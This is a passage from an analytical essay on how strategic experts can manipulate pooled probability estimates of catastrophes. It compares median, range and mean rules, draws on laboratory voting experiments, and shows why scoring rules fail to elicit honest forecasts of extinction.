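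Resistance to false reports is also less useful if the middle of the panel is poorly informed. Dietrich and List prove that the median becomes more reliable as a group grows if members judge independently and each has less than a 50% chance of overestimating and less than a 50% chance of underestimating. They call these assumptions very unrealistic, because experts talk to each other and rely on much of the same evidence. If that evidence leads most of a field to underestimate the probability of a catastrophe, a larger panel will not correct the median, and the few experts who see the danger will have no effect on it.

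### Catastrophes that depend on several steps

Everything so far concerns the probability of a single event. Analysts often estimate a catastrophe's probability in steps, and medians can then contradict one another. Suppose again that a catastrophe can happen only after a warning sign, and that three experts give these estimates:

| | Sign appears | Catastrophe if the sign appears | Catastrophe overall |
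|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 4% | 2% |
| Ben | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Carla | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Median | 30% | 20% | 3% |

Each expert's overall figure is the product of their figures for the two steps, but the median overall figure is not the product of the two step medians, which is 6% (30% of 20%). A decision-maker would take precaution if they used that product, but not if they used the median overall figure. Dietrich and List find the same problem in a panel that estimates a country's productivity, employment and GDP. The median estimates of productivity and employment imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion.

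There is a proof that, when three or more quantities depend on one another, no non-manipulable rule can accept every consistent set of reports, always give a consistent answer, treat the experts alike, and be neutral whenever the panel splits between two sets of answers. Taking the highest report already fails the last condition, since it favours whichever side gives the higher number.

Their 2023 theorem does not assume equal treatment or neutrality. It covers any rule that turns the experts' probabilities for several related events into one coherent set of probabilities. If such a rule is non-manipulable and adopts any opinion that all the experts share, it must make one expert a dictator. The proof first shows that under a non-manipulable rule, the pooled probability of each event can depend only on the reports about that event. An older theorem then leaves only weighted averages, which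 an expert can manipulate by exaggerating unless one expert has all the weight.

In this example, the median cannot be used because the median probabilities of the three possible outcomes add up to only 97%. They are 70% for no sign, 24% for a false alarm (a sign but no catastrophe) and 3% for a catastrophe.

The range avoids this difficulty because it contains many sets of probabilities, each of which adds up to 100%. The upper bounds for the three outcomes are 90%, 48% and 6%. They add up to 144%, which is harmless because nobody claims that all three are correct at once. Each upper bound is the highest report for that outcome, so an accuracy-minded expert cannot bring it closer to his belief by lying. The range loses this advantage over the median if the decision-maker reduces it to one set of probabilities, for example by averaging the experts' estimates.

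Dietrich and List discuss two partial remedies for the median. One is the premise-based approach, in which the panel takes medians only for the basic quantities and calculates the rest from them. In the example, this gives 30% for the sign, 20% for the second step and 6% overall. No one can bring the median for either step closer to their own estimate by misreporting it, but an expert can still manipulate the overall figure this way. Ben believes that the overall probability is 3%, though he puts the second step at 30%, higher than his colleagues do. If he reports 10% for that step instead, its median falls to 10% and the overall figure becomes exactly 3%.

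An advocate can safely misreport his views without knowing what his colleagues think. *Strategyproof judgment aggregation under partial information* describes a committee that grants a candidate tenure only if majorities accept three separate premises. A member who accepts some of the premises but wants to stop the appointment can safely vote no on all three, because this either blocks the candidate or makes no difference. An advocate of inaction can similarly report a probability of zero for every step of a catastrophe. The premise-based approach also depends on which quantities the panel treats as basic, and Dietrich and List point out that a system as interconnected as the climate may have no clear set of basic quantities.

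The other remedy works only if the experts fall in the same order on every question. If the first expert is the most optimistic about both steps and the third is the most pessimistic about both, the second is in the middle on both, so the medians are her estimates and are therefore consistent. This could happen in a field that divides cleanly into optimists and pessimists, but it doesn't happen in the example, where Ana gives the highest probability of the three experts for the sign and the lowest for the second step.

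### Pooling whole distributions

Experts may also disagree about how severe a disaster would be. Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, study panels in which each expert gives a probability for every outcome on an ordered scale, such as the scale of volcanic eruptions. They focus on cases where nobody can pay the experts for accuracy, because the event is far in the future or a bad decision could be disastrous.

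Laraki and Varloot solve this by pooling cumulative probabilities. For each level of severity, every expert's report implies a probability that the outcome will be no worse than that level, and the decision-maker applies a Moulin-type rule to those probabilities. They call a method level-strategyproof if no expert can move any of the pooled cumulative probabilities towards his own by misreporting. This property suits a decision that depends on whether the probability of passing some danger point is high enough.

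In the warning-sign example, the outcomes from mildest to worst are no sign, a false alarm and a catastrophe. Ana, Ben and Carla put the probability of no sign at 50%, 90% and 70%, so the median is 70%. They put the probability of nothing worse than a false alarm at 98%, 97% and 94%, so the median is 97%. The pooled probabilities are therefore 70% for no sign, 27% for a false alarm and 3% for a catastrophe, which add up to 100%.

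This is consistent with Dietrich and List's theorem because the protection covers only cumulative probabilities. Carla believes that a false alarm has a probability of 24%. If she raises her figure for no sign from 70% to 73% and lowers her figure for a false alarm from 24% to 21%, the pooled probability of a false alarm falls from 27% to 24%, matching her belief. Laraki and Varloot prove that only dictatorships are level-strategyproof and also calculate every event's pooled probability from the reports about that event alone. The lack of protection for individual events matters when the best policy depends on an intermediate outcome, as in the earlier example of medium climate sensitivity.

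The decision-maker can use a rank other than the median. If she takes the lowest cumulative probability at each level, she follows whichever expert is most worried about exceeding that level, as a maxmin decision-maker would. Laraki and Varloot prove that methods using a fixed rank are the only level-strategyproof ones that treat experts alike and meet two further conditions. The pooled probability must be zero for any event that all the experts consider impossible, and positive for any interval of the scale that they all consider possible.

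These methods can give a minority opinion no weight. If two experts are certain that a volcano will stay quiet and a third is certain that it will erupt, the median gives an eruption a probability of zero. Laraki and Varloot therefore propose another level-strategyproof method, which would give an eruption a probability of one third here. This requires evenly spaced fixed ballots, which for a panel of five are at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.

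When the catastrophe is unlikely, this alternative behaves much like the upper bound. In the running example, all five honest reports are below 20%, so the median of the reports and the fixed ballots is the highest report, 3%. The lowest fixed ballot prevents any one expert from raising the result above 20%, even by reporting 100%. But 20% is five times the threshold, so an advocate of precaution could still change the policy by reporting 4.1%.

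## What happens when every expert expects the others to exaggerate

So far, one expert has misreported while the others' reports stayed fixed. If his colleagues expect him to exaggerate, they may exaggerate in response. When the decision-maker averages the reports, the exaggeration can escalate until almost every report is at zero or 100%. Under the range rule, one determined advocate at each end is enough to make the range uninformative.

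### The contest over an average

Chambers and colleagues consider two accuracy-minded experts who know each other's beliefs. If one believes the probability is p and the other reports r, the first would like to report 2p − r, because the average of 2p − r and r is p. He reports 0% if 2p − r is negative and 100% if it is above 100%.

Suppose two experts are forecasting a recession. The optimist believes its probability is 20%, and the pessimist believes it is 40%. Honest reports would average 30%, but the pessimist can raise the average to 40% by reporting 60%. The optimist would then have to report −20% to bring it down to 20%, so the best he can do is report zero. That lowers the average to 30%, and the pessimist restores it to 40% by reporting 80%. Neither can now move the average closer to his own belief. Their reports are 80 points apart, although their beliefs differ by only 20.

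The pessimist gets exactly what she wants because the optimist's report reaches 0% before hers reaches 100%. In general, with two experts, the pooled probability is the median of their two beliefs and 50%. If the beliefs lie on opposite sides of 50%, the experts report 0% and 100%, and the average is 50%. The decision-maker then can't tell whether they believe 45% and 55% or 5% and 95%.

With more experts, the result is the median of a set containing both their beliefs and evenly spaced fixed numbers. Laraki and Varloot propose that the decision-maker use this formula instead of the ordinary median. Here she takes an ordinary mean, and the experts' attempts to manipulate it produce the same result.

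In the running example, the formula again gives the highest belief, 3%. The four experts who consider 3% too high report zero, and the fifth reports 15%, which makes the mean 3%. Honest reports would have given a mean of 1.32%. The decision-maker therefore ends up with the most worried expert's estimate, even if she chose the mean to keep that expert from determining hers.

Renault and Trannoy (2011) show in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* that when everyone in a large group tries to pull the mean towards their own belief, it settles where the share of people who want a higher figure equals the figure itself. Suppose that 950 experts believe the probability of a catastrophe is 1% and 50 believe it is 50%. If they report honestly, the mean is 3.45%, which is below the 4% threshold for precaution. If they report strategically instead, the 50 report 100%, the 950 report zero,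 and the mean is 5%.

Renault and Trannoy also calculate that if a large group's honest mean is one half, strategic reports can move it by at most about 21 percentage points. If the honest mean is below one quarter, the distortion can exceed the gap between the honest mean and the median. In the running example, the distortion is 1.68 points and the gap is 0.32. For rare catastrophes, strategic reporting may therefore matter more than the difference between the mean and the median, even to someone who prefers the mean because it takes account of how strongly experts disagree.

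The contest can also leave every expert worse off. Chambers and colleagues give an example with three possible outcomes, which could be low, medium and high climate sensitivity. One expert gives low and medium a probability of 50% each, and the other gives medium and high 50% each. Honest reports would average 25%, 50% and 25%. But each expert overstates the outcome that the other considers impossible, and the average becomes one third for each outcome, even though both experts believe the probability of medium sensitivity is 50%. If society invests according to the pooled probabilities, both experts would prefer the result of honest reports.

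These examples assume that the experts know one another's beliefs. Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2015), in *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games*, assume instead that each expert has private information and knows only which way the others are biased. An expert with an upward bias raises his report to gain influence, then raises it again to offset the colleagues he expects to report too low. Those colleagues lower their reports further for the same reason. Only a limit on what experts may report can stop this, and every expert, with at most one exception, sometimes reaches that limit. An expert at the limit sends the same report for many different beliefs, so the decision-maker cannot work out which of them he holds.

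### A range from 0 to 100%

Accuracy-minded experts do not start such a contest under the range rule, because exaggerating still gains them nothing, however much their colleagues exaggerate.

Advocates behave differently. An advocate who wants precaution whatever the probability may be unsure of the decision-maker's threshold. If he reports 4.1% and the threshold turns out to be 5%, his exaggeration achieves nothing. Reporting 100% serves him at least as well, whatever the threshold is and whatever the others report. For the same reason, an advocate who always wants inaction can do no better than report zero. Neither advocate has to predict what anyone else will do.

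With one such advocate at each end, the range runs from 0 to 100%, whether the other experts believe 0.1% or 12%. The policy then depends only on the decision rule:

- Under maxmin, the worst-case expected cost is 100 for inaction and 52 for precaution, so the decision-maker always takes precaution.
- Under alpha-maxmin, she acts as if the probability of catastrophe were α, so she takes precaution whenever α is above 4%.
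- Under Bewley's rule, she always keeps the default.

She would have made the same choice if she had consulted nobody and treated every probability as possible. Under maxmin, the advocate of precaution can cause this alone, because the lower bound does not affect the decision.

Under averaging, almost everyone exaggerates, but under maxmin a camp needs only one exaggerated report. If lying has some downside, such as a risk to one's reputation, each advocate of precaution would rather leave it to a colleague, and one who expects someone else to report 100% may as well be honest. A panel with several advocates could therefore produce mostly honest reports. This doesn't help the decision-maker, who needs all of the advocates to avoid exaggerating.

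### Discounting an exaggerated report

A decision-maker who is free to interpret experts' reports doesn't have to take a reported probability of 100% at face value. Economists study this problem with models in which an informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel (1982) show in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

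For example, suppose the decision-maker can spend any amount on precaution and wants her spending to fit the probability of the catastrophe. Before she consults an expert, every probability from 0 to 10% seems equally likely to her. The expert knows the probability, but wants her to spend as if it were one percentage point higher. If she believed any exact figure he gave, he would always add a point, so she can't believe his exact figures.

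He can still credibly tell her whether the probability is above or below 3%. She acts on the middle of the interval he reports, which is 1.5% for "below" and 6.5% for "above". If the probability is exactly 3%, he would like her to act on 4%, which is equally far from 1.5% and 6.5%. Below 3% he prefers the lower figure and above 3% the higher one, so he has no reason to lie. If he tried to divide the scale more finely, she would have no reason to believe him. If he wanted her to act on a figure three points too high, no message from him would be credible.

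Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds the assumption that bigger lies leave the sender worse off, whether because of audits, the work of falsifying evidence, or a dislike of lying. In the equilibria Kartik studies, the sender almost always claims more than the truth, but the receiver expects this and adjusts, so she is not systematically deceived. The sender still exaggerates because the receiver would assume an honest figure was inflated too, and would conclude that the truth was lower than it is. The receiver can work out the truth from a modest claim, but senders with the highest true values run out of room to exaggerate and make the same claims as one another, so she can't tell them apart.

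Suppose the decision-maker knows that the fifth expert always adds 1.1 percentage points to the probability he believes. When he reports 4.1%, she can infer he believes 3% and choose inaction. But if she has committed to the range rule and maxmin, she must use 4.1% as the upper bound and choose precaution, even though she knows he has exaggerated.

She may have good reasons for this commitment. The range appeals partly because it includes every opinion without requiring her to decide whom to trust, and she would have to decide that if she discounted one expert's report. Institutions may also forbid discounting. Rausser and colleagues point out that many bodies that average reports must do so passively, without trying to work out what their contributors really think.

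Discounting also harms honest experts. If an expert honestly reports 4.5% and the decision-maker subtracts 1.1 points, she gets 3.4% and ignores a real warning. He would have to exaggerate to convey what he believes. Under the range rule, he can report 4.5% and know that she will use it. Discounting works well only if she knows how much each expert exaggerates, and she has no record of outcomes to learn this from when the catastrophe has never happened.

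### Experts who hold back

Some experts instead have a reason to understate the probability. Under maxmin, an expert who shares the decision-maker's threshold can safely be honest if learning his colleagues' beliefs wouldn't change his own, which Chambers and colleagues call stubborn disagreement. But he may treat their estimates as evidence. His report then affects the policy only if everyone else reports 4% or less, and in that case his own high estimate is more likely to be wrong.

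David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks made a similar argument about voting in 1996. As Rausser and colleagues summarise it, a rational voter should assume their vote is decisive and consider what the other voters must have seen for that to be true. Honest voting is then often a mistake, even when everyone wants the same outcome. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a related problem they call the unilateralist's curse. If any member of a group can act alone, the one who acts is likely to be the one who most overestimates the benefits.

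For example, suppose there is a 30% chance that a hidden danger exists. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if the danger exists and 1% if it doesn't. Each of five experts privately runs a test that gives an alarm 70% of the time if the danger exists and 30% of the time if it doesn't. An expert whose test gives an alarm puts the chance of the danger at 50% and the probability of catastrophe at 5.5%. An expert whose test gives no alarm puts the probability of catastrophe at about 2.4%.

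If all five experts report honestly, a single alarm is enough for maxmin to select precaution, so it does so 83% of the time even when there is no danger. An expert with an alarm therefore changes the decision only if the other four tests are reassuring. In that case the probability of catastrophe is only about 1.3%, which is too low to justify precaution, so he does better to report 4% or less.

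But the experts can't all hold back every time. If they did, an expert could learn nothing about a colleague's test from a low report, so an expert with an alarm would be right to report it. If they all follow the same strategy, the only stable one is to report an alarm about 36% of the time.

| What the decision-maker uses | How experts report | Chance of precaution if the danger exists | Chance of precaution if it does not |
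|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound (maxmin) | Honestly | 99.8% | 83% |
| Upper bound (maxmin) | Often hold back an alarm | 76% | 43% |
| Median | Honestly | 84% | 16% |

Holding back roughly halves the number of unnecessary precautions, but the panel now misses the danger about a quarter of the time. Under the median, these experts have no reason to hold back. One expert's report changes the policy only if the other four are evenly split, and then his own test is the best guide. The median with honest reports leads to fewer unnecessary precautions and fewer missed dangers than the upper bound with experts who hold back. A decision-maker who chose maxmin out of deliberate caution might still prefer honest reports and 83% unnecessary precautions, but experts who hold back would undo some of that caution without telling her.

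An expert will hold back only if he reasons in this way and trusts his colleagues to have independent evidence. If he suspects that some of them understate the danger for their own reasons, he learns less from their low reports and has more reason to speak up.

Under the range rule, some experts' restraint can't offset others' exaggeration. If one expert holds back a sincere 5.5% and an advocate reports 100%, the decision-maker loses the honest report and still gets an upper bound of 100%. If the panel has no advocate, the sincere warning may be missing when it is needed.

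### Experiments on voting

Economists have tested the theory of averaging in the laboratory, using votes instead of probabilities. They assign each participant a target and pay more the closer the group's result comes to it. Participants resemble accuracy-minded experts, except that their targets come from the experimenter instead of from evidence about a catastrophe. They may also feel freer to exaggerate than an expert would, because voting 100 with a target of 60 is a move in a game rather than a false statement of fact. None of the experiments described here tested a range rule.

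Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, had 135 students at the University of Cyprus vote in groups of five on a whole number from 1 to 100. For a third of the students, the result was the mean of the group's votes; for another third, it was the mean without the highest and lowest votes; and for the rest, it was the median. Each student had a target number and earned 100 points minus the distance between the target and the result. Students knew the targets of everyone in their group, saw the votes as they came in, and could change their own until time ran out. They played 80 rounds, or 76 in one session because of a technical problem, and the groups changed every round. Ten random rounds counted for payment.

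In theory, nearly everyone should vote for one end of the scale or the other under both the mean and the mildly trimmed mean. Dropping the highest and lowest votes does not prevent this, because if two people vote 100, one of those votes still counts. The table gives the average distances on the 100-point scale.

| Rule | Result to strategic prediction | Result to outcome of honest voting | Vote to voter's own target |
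|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.63 | 8.45 | 20.28 |
| Mean without highest and lowest votes | 6.30 | 9.41 | 19.53 |
| Median | 2.30 | 2.30 | 12.54 |

(Under the median, strategic and honest voting lead to the same result.)

Most votes were at the ends of the scale under both the mean and the trimmed mean, and the small difference between the two rules in how far people strayed from their targets was not statistically significant. The results under these rules were closer to the strategic prediction than to honest voting. When Louis and colleagues modelled the results as a mixture of strategic and honest voting, the strategic prediction had a weight of 77% and honest voting 23%. They chose sets of targets for which the rules should give different results, so the gaps between the rules may be smaller in an ordinary group.

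Under the median rule, the student with the middle target voted an average of 2.78 points away from it. Students with the most extreme targets missed theirs by an average of 18.60 points, although they had nothing to gain by doing so. Such misses don't affect the median, which stays the same if a vote above it moves from 80 to 98. Under the range rule, the same careless vote could raise the upper bound by 18 points. But people with extreme views would then have more influence, so they might vote more carefully.

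*Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) found even less honesty. In Karlsruhe, 120 participants in groups of five divided 100 units of money among three public projects. Half the groups used the mean of their members' votes. The rest used the median vote for each project, scaled to make the three amounts total 100. Participants played several rounds knowing only their own ideal division, and then several more knowing everyone's.

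Only 6.18% of the votes under the mean were honest. Among participants who had something to gain from misreporting, honesty fell from 21.05% in the first round to 2.34% in the fifth. They did not know what the others wanted, but seeing the group's result after each round was enough to show them which way to exaggerate. Almost half of all votes under the mean matched the predicted strategy or came within 10% of it. People did worse at finding the best strategy when it was not simply to put everything on their favourite project.

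Under the scaled median, 18.96% of the votes were honest, three times the share under the mean. Theory suggests a far higher share, since honesty was part of the most obvious equilibrium for 18 of the 20 roles. Still, about 60% of the votes were as good as any other the participant could have cast if the rest of the group was honest. People whose vote could not change the result often voted for something other than their ideal, and some said they had tried to irritate the others. Participants in the middle position, whose votes did matter, were more honest, especially when they knew everyone's ideals, in which case 41.67% of their votes were honest, compared with 18.98% for the others. A decision-maker who uses a median therefore can't assume that each report is honest, even if the pooled figure is sound.

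*Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* (Marchese and Montefiori, 2011) reports an earlier experiment in which participants chose the quantity of a public good by averaging their votes. Renault and Trannoy say that it found no strong misrepresentation and that the results lay between the predictions for honest and strategic voting, while Puppe and Rollmann consider it in line with their own finding of extreme votes. The Cyprus experiment makes these descriptions easier to reconcile, because most of its votes were extreme and its results still fell partway between the two predictions.

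People exaggerated much less when they voted on a real donation. Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, emailed 510 students in Karlsruhe, inviting them to help divide €100 per group between a campus bike workshop and a campus garden. Fifteen groups of 17 used the mean vote and fifteen used the median. Of the 140 students who voted, 74 were in groups that used the mean. Nearly all of those 74 would have given everything to one project if they had voted strategically, but votes under the two rules did not differ significantly in average or spread. Only five of the 74 said they had not voted for what they really wanted, compared with six of the 66 in groups that used the median.

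These figures rest on the students' own accounts of what they wanted, which the researchers could not check. The students voted only once, did not know how the others would vote, and gained no money from the result. An expert who answers a single anonymous survey is in a similar position. Members of a standing panel know one another's views and have seen their reports affect policy, so they are more like the laboratory participants, who learned to exaggerate within a few rounds.

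## Why payment for accuracy fails when the catastrophe never resolves

A decision-maker can make exaggeration costly by paying experts for accuracy. She waits to see whether the catastrophe happens, then pays each expert more the closer his report came to the outcome. She can test weather forecasters this way every day. But an expert on catastrophes may have to wait decades for his money, and if the catastrophe is human extinction, he can never collect for having predicted it.

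### How a scoring rule rewards honesty

A scoring rule is a formula that sets an expert's payment based on his report and the outcome. It is proper if he cannot raise his expected payment by reporting something other than his belief, and strictly proper if any other report lowers it. The best-known example is the quadratic score, or Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950.

Let x be 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it does not. An expert who reports q receives

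k[1 − (x − q)²],

where k is the scale of the payment. With k at 1000, a report of 3% earns 999.1 if there is no catastrophe and 59.1 if there is one.

To see that the rule is strictly proper, suppose the expert believes the probability is p. The squared error he expects is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

His report does not affect the last term, so reporting q instead of his belief p costs him k(q − p)² on average, which is zero only when q = p.

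### Adding a stake in the policy

An advocate also cares what the decision-maker does with his report. Let r be the chance that he ever receives the payment. Suppose he already has the highest belief on the panel, so his report sets the upper bound, and that he gains in proportion to how far he raises it, with b the gain from raising it all the way from 0 to 100%. This fits a decision-maker who spends on precaution in proportion to the upper bound, or an advocate who thinks the decision-maker's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale.

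Compared with honesty, reporting q gains him b(q − p) in influence and costs him kr(q − p)² in expected payment. The difference is greatest when

q = p + b/(2kr),

or at 100% if the formula gives more than that.

With k = 1000 and b = 10, an expert who is sure to be paid exaggerates by half a percentage point, so the fifth expert in the running example reports 3.5% instead of 3%. If the chance of payment is 1%, he exaggerates by fifty points and reports 53%. The decision-maker would have to raise k to 100,000 to bring the exaggeration back to half a point.

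If she used the mean instead, the exaggeration in a panel of five would shrink to 0.1 points when payment is certain and 10 points when the chance of payment is 1%. In a panel of fifty, it would be a tenth as large.

An advocate whose belief is below his colleagues' highest report gains nothing from exaggerating until he exceeds that report. Exaggerating is still worthwhile if their highest report is below p + b/(4kr), which is 25 percentage points above his belief when the chance of payment is 1%. The expert who believes 0.1% would therefore report 50.1% if he were the advocate.

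Exaggeration costs even less when the advocate knows that the threshold is 4%. The fifth expert then needs to raise his report by only slightly more than one percentage point, which costs him about 0.1 when k is 1000. If precaution is worth 10 to him, the decision-maker can deter him only by raising k to about 100,000 if payment is certain, or to about 10 million if the chance of payment is 1%.

### Extinction

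If the catastrophe is human extinction, the expert can be paid only if it does not happen. Under the quadratic score, an expert who reports probability q receives k(1 − q²) if he is paid after survival and nothing otherwise. If he believes the probability is p, his expected payment is kr(1 − p)(1 − q²), where r is now the chance of payment given survival. This is largest when q = 0, so an expert with no stake in the policy does best to report zero, whether he believes the probability is 0.1% or 50%.

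A different formula would not help. If an expert who reports q is paid f(q) on survival, he expects to receive r(1 − p)f(q), where p is the probability of catastrophe he believes. His belief changes how much he expects to receive, but the same report earns the most for every belief below 100%.

For an advocate whose report sets the upper bound, the best report becomes

q = b/(2kr(1 − p)),

again up to a limit of 100%. When p is small, 1 − p is close to one, so his belief hardly matters. With k = 1000 and b = 10, and payment certain on survival, he reports 0.50% if he believes 0.1% and 0.52% if he believes 3%. The second of these is an understatement. If the chance of payment is 1%, the two reports are 50.1% and 51.5%. The decision-maker learns roughly how much the advocate cares about the policy, but almost nothing about the risk.

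The decision-maker could pay part of the score in advance, because an expert can spend that money even if humanity later dies out. If he reports a probability q, she could pay him k(2q − q²) now and k(1 − 2q) if humanity survives to an agreed date. An expert who values money equally at both dates would do best to report the probability p that he believes. But if he values the second payment at only a fraction r of its amount, because it is distant or uncertain, his best report is 1 − r(1 − p). An expert who believes 3% would report 12.7% if r were 0.9 and 51.5% if r were 0.5, even with no stake in the policy. The decision-maker could increase the second payment to compensate, but she would have to know how much each expert discounts it.

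### Waiting until 2100

People who give a high probability of human extinction can never be rewarded for it, because nobody would be left to collect if they were right. For example, the forecasting site Metaculus has hosted the question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* since 2017, and it is due to resolve on 2 January 2100. At one point 1,285 people had answered, and the community forecast was 1%, with a spread from 0.1% to 8%.

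The wait would make a payment less effective even if people were sure to survive. Suppose experts are asked whether a pandemic will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, about 73 years from now. An expert who discounts future money at 3% a year values a payment in 2100 at about 12% of the same payment today. That has the same effect as a 12% chance of payment, so the advocate with k = 1000 and b = 10 exaggerates by 4.3 points. At a discount rate of 5%, he exaggerates by about 18 points. The expert may also die before 2100, and the organisation that promised the money may close.

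Forecasting researchers recognise that distant events pose a problem. *Improving judgments of existential risk* argues that better forecasts would be very valuable even if the gains were limited to the next one to five years. It focuses on reciprocal scoring, which asks top forecasters to predict one another's judgments so that forecasts can be scored without waiting for the event.

### Small probabilities and the logarithmic score

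Another weakness of the quadratic score is that it barely penalizes a tenfold exaggeration when the event is rare. An expert who believes 0.1% but reports 1% loses only 0.081 on average out of a possible 1000. If he believed 50% and reported 60%, he would lose 10.

Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, examine a true probability of 0.1%, comparable to an estimate for a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck. They point out that the quadratic score depends on absolute errors, so a forecast of zero scores better on average than any forecast more than twice the true probability. Zero would therefore beat 0.3%, even though an official who relied on the zero forecast would ignore the danger.

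*The problem with the Brier score* concludes that the score over-encourages forecasts of very small or zero probabilities. An expert who knows his own belief still does best to report it. But if that belief is 0.1%, his average penalty for reporting zero is only 0.001, so the payment gives him little reason to work out the figure carefully.

The logarithmic score responds to relative errors. It adds k ln(q) to a fixed fee if the event happens and k ln(1 − q) if it does not. Both terms are negative or zero, so the expert can lose part of his fee or more than all of it. With k = 1000, an expert who believes the probability is 0.1% but reports 1% loses 6.7 on average, over eighty times as much as under the quadratic score.

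This table gives the best report for an advocate whose own estimate is 3%, with k = 1000 and b = 10. The chance of payment in the last column is conditional on survival.

| Chance of payment | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score | Quadratic score, extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5% | 3.03% | 0.52% |
| 10% | 8% | 3.3% | 5.2% |
| 1% | 53% | 17% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Until payment becomes very unlikely, the logarithmic score does much better, partly because it puts more money at risk. An expert who honestly reports 0.1% loses 6,908 if the event happens, and one who reports zero owes an infinite amount. Few experts would accept such terms or be able to pay. The score also fails for extinction, where the expert still earns the most by reporting zero.

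### What one outcome can show

Suppose an expert believes the probability of a catastrophe is 3% but reports 4.1%. Under the quadratic score, he receives about 0.8 less than he would have for an honest report if the catastrophe does not happen, and 21 more if it does. Honesty pays better on average only because he thinks the catastrophe is so unlikely.

A proper score can influence an expert before a single event, provided he expects to be paid. But the outcome can't show the decision-maker whether the expert was honest. If no catastrophe follows, that is what he would have expected whether he believed the probability was 0.1% or 4.1%. If one does follow, an expert who exaggerated looks wiser than his honest colleagues.

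Telling a true rate of 3% from one of 4.1% with reasonable confidence would take nearly a thousand comparable cases, and nobody can observe a thousand independent chances of a world war. Seismologists, by contrast, can divide a region into many small cells and score a forecast for each one. Even so, Serafini and colleagues recommend calculating confidence intervals for the difference between two forecasts' scores, and expressing no preference when there are too few data to separate them.

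### Catastrophes that leave someone to pay

Payment for accuracy is more likely to work when the question is whether a pandemic or a war will begin within five years, because the expert and the paying institution could both survive either event. If r is close to one and k is large compared with the expert's stake, he has little reason to exaggerate by much.

A severe disaster could still make payment less likely. Suppose an expert believes the probability of catastrophe is 3% and thinks he is half as likely to be paid after a catastrophe as he would be otherwise. A proper score then rewards him for reporting the probability of catastrophe among the cases in which he is paid, which is about 1.5%. If the catastrophe is extinction, he is never paid after it, so his best report is zero.

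How much the expert values the money also affects his best report. An expert who thinks a war would ruin him may value a payment twice as much after a war as he would without one. If he thinks the probability of war is 3%, his best report is 5.8%, because a higher report earns more if war comes, when he needs the money most. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues mention a similar problem with payments in two currencies in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*. When the exchange rate depends on whether the event happens, the expert's best report under the quadratic score depends on which currency he receives.

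### Experts with other interests

*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988; republished in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) analyzes how an expert's finances can affect the probability he reports. A scoring rule still elicits his belief if he values each extra unit of money equally, even if he would gain or lose from the event. But if the value he places on extra money depends on how much he already has, the rule can fail even when he has no stake in the event.

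Risk aversion is the most familiar reason. According to *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, Winkler and Murphy showed in 1970 that for some utility functions, a risk-averse forecaster moves his report towards equal probabilities and a risk-seeking one moves his towards the extremes. For a rare catastrophe, moving towards equal probabilities means exaggerating. Suppose an expert has no other wealth and his utility is the square root of the payment. If he believes the probability is 3%, he maximises his expected utility under the quadratic score by reporting about 7.5%, well above the 4% threshold, even though he has no stake in the policy.

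Kadane and Winkler found that this distortion disappears as the payments shrink towards zero, provided the expert has no stake in the event. For an advocate, smaller payments increase the distortion, since b/(2kr) grows as k falls. A decision-maker who doesn't know whether she faces a risk-averse expert or an advocate therefore can't tell whether to pay less or more.

If experts were paid in lottery tickets, a better score would raise their chance of winning a fixed prize. An expert with no outside stake would then have no reason to avoid risk in his score. Kadane and Winkler likewise found that a lottery method elicits such an expert's belief. An advocate would still exaggerate, because the lottery doesn't change his interest in the policy.

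*Eliciting beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2013) uses theory and an experiment to study how reported probabilities change when payments rise, when a risk-averse forecaster has a financial stake in the event, and when he can hedge. It found complex distortions in all three cases. The direction of the distortion can depend on the expert's investments. A risk-averse expert who would lose money in a pandemic can use the score as insurance by reporting a high probability, while one who holds shares in a vaccine maker can reduce his overall risk by reporting a low one.

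### Paying the expert to be indifferent

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2012) studies an expert who cares about the decision. If the decision-maker knows how much each policy is worth to the expert, she can offset that benefit. Boutilier proves that honesty is optimal for the expert exactly when the payment equals a proper score minus the expert's own benefit from the chosen policy.

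Suppose the fifth expert gains 10 if the decision-maker chooses precaution. She promises him the usual score but deducts 10 if she does choose it. The deduction cancels his gain, so only the score affects what he reports. If he could refuse to take part, she might have to pay him 10 for inaction instead of deducting 10 for precaution. For this reason, Boutilier advises consulting experts whose interests are small or close to the decision-maker's own.

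The method also has some value when the catastrophe never resolves. If the expert's benefit depends only on the policy, the decision-maker can make the deduction as soon as she acts. The expert then has no reason to lie. Without a score he has no financial reason to be honest either, but a mild preference for telling the truth would be enough to make him do so.

It is hard for the decision-maker to know how much the policy is worth to the expert. Boutilier shows that if she knows each of the expert's benefits to within δ, his gain from misreporting is at most 2δ, or δ if she estimates them all the same way, such as by taking the midpoint of the possible values. That may still be enough for him to misreport and change the policy. If she deducts 10 from his payment and precaution is worth 10.5 to him, the remaining 0.5 is five times what he loses by raising his report from 3% to just above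 4%. Under the range rule, she would also need to estimate the stake of every expert on the panel, because any of them could set the upper bound.

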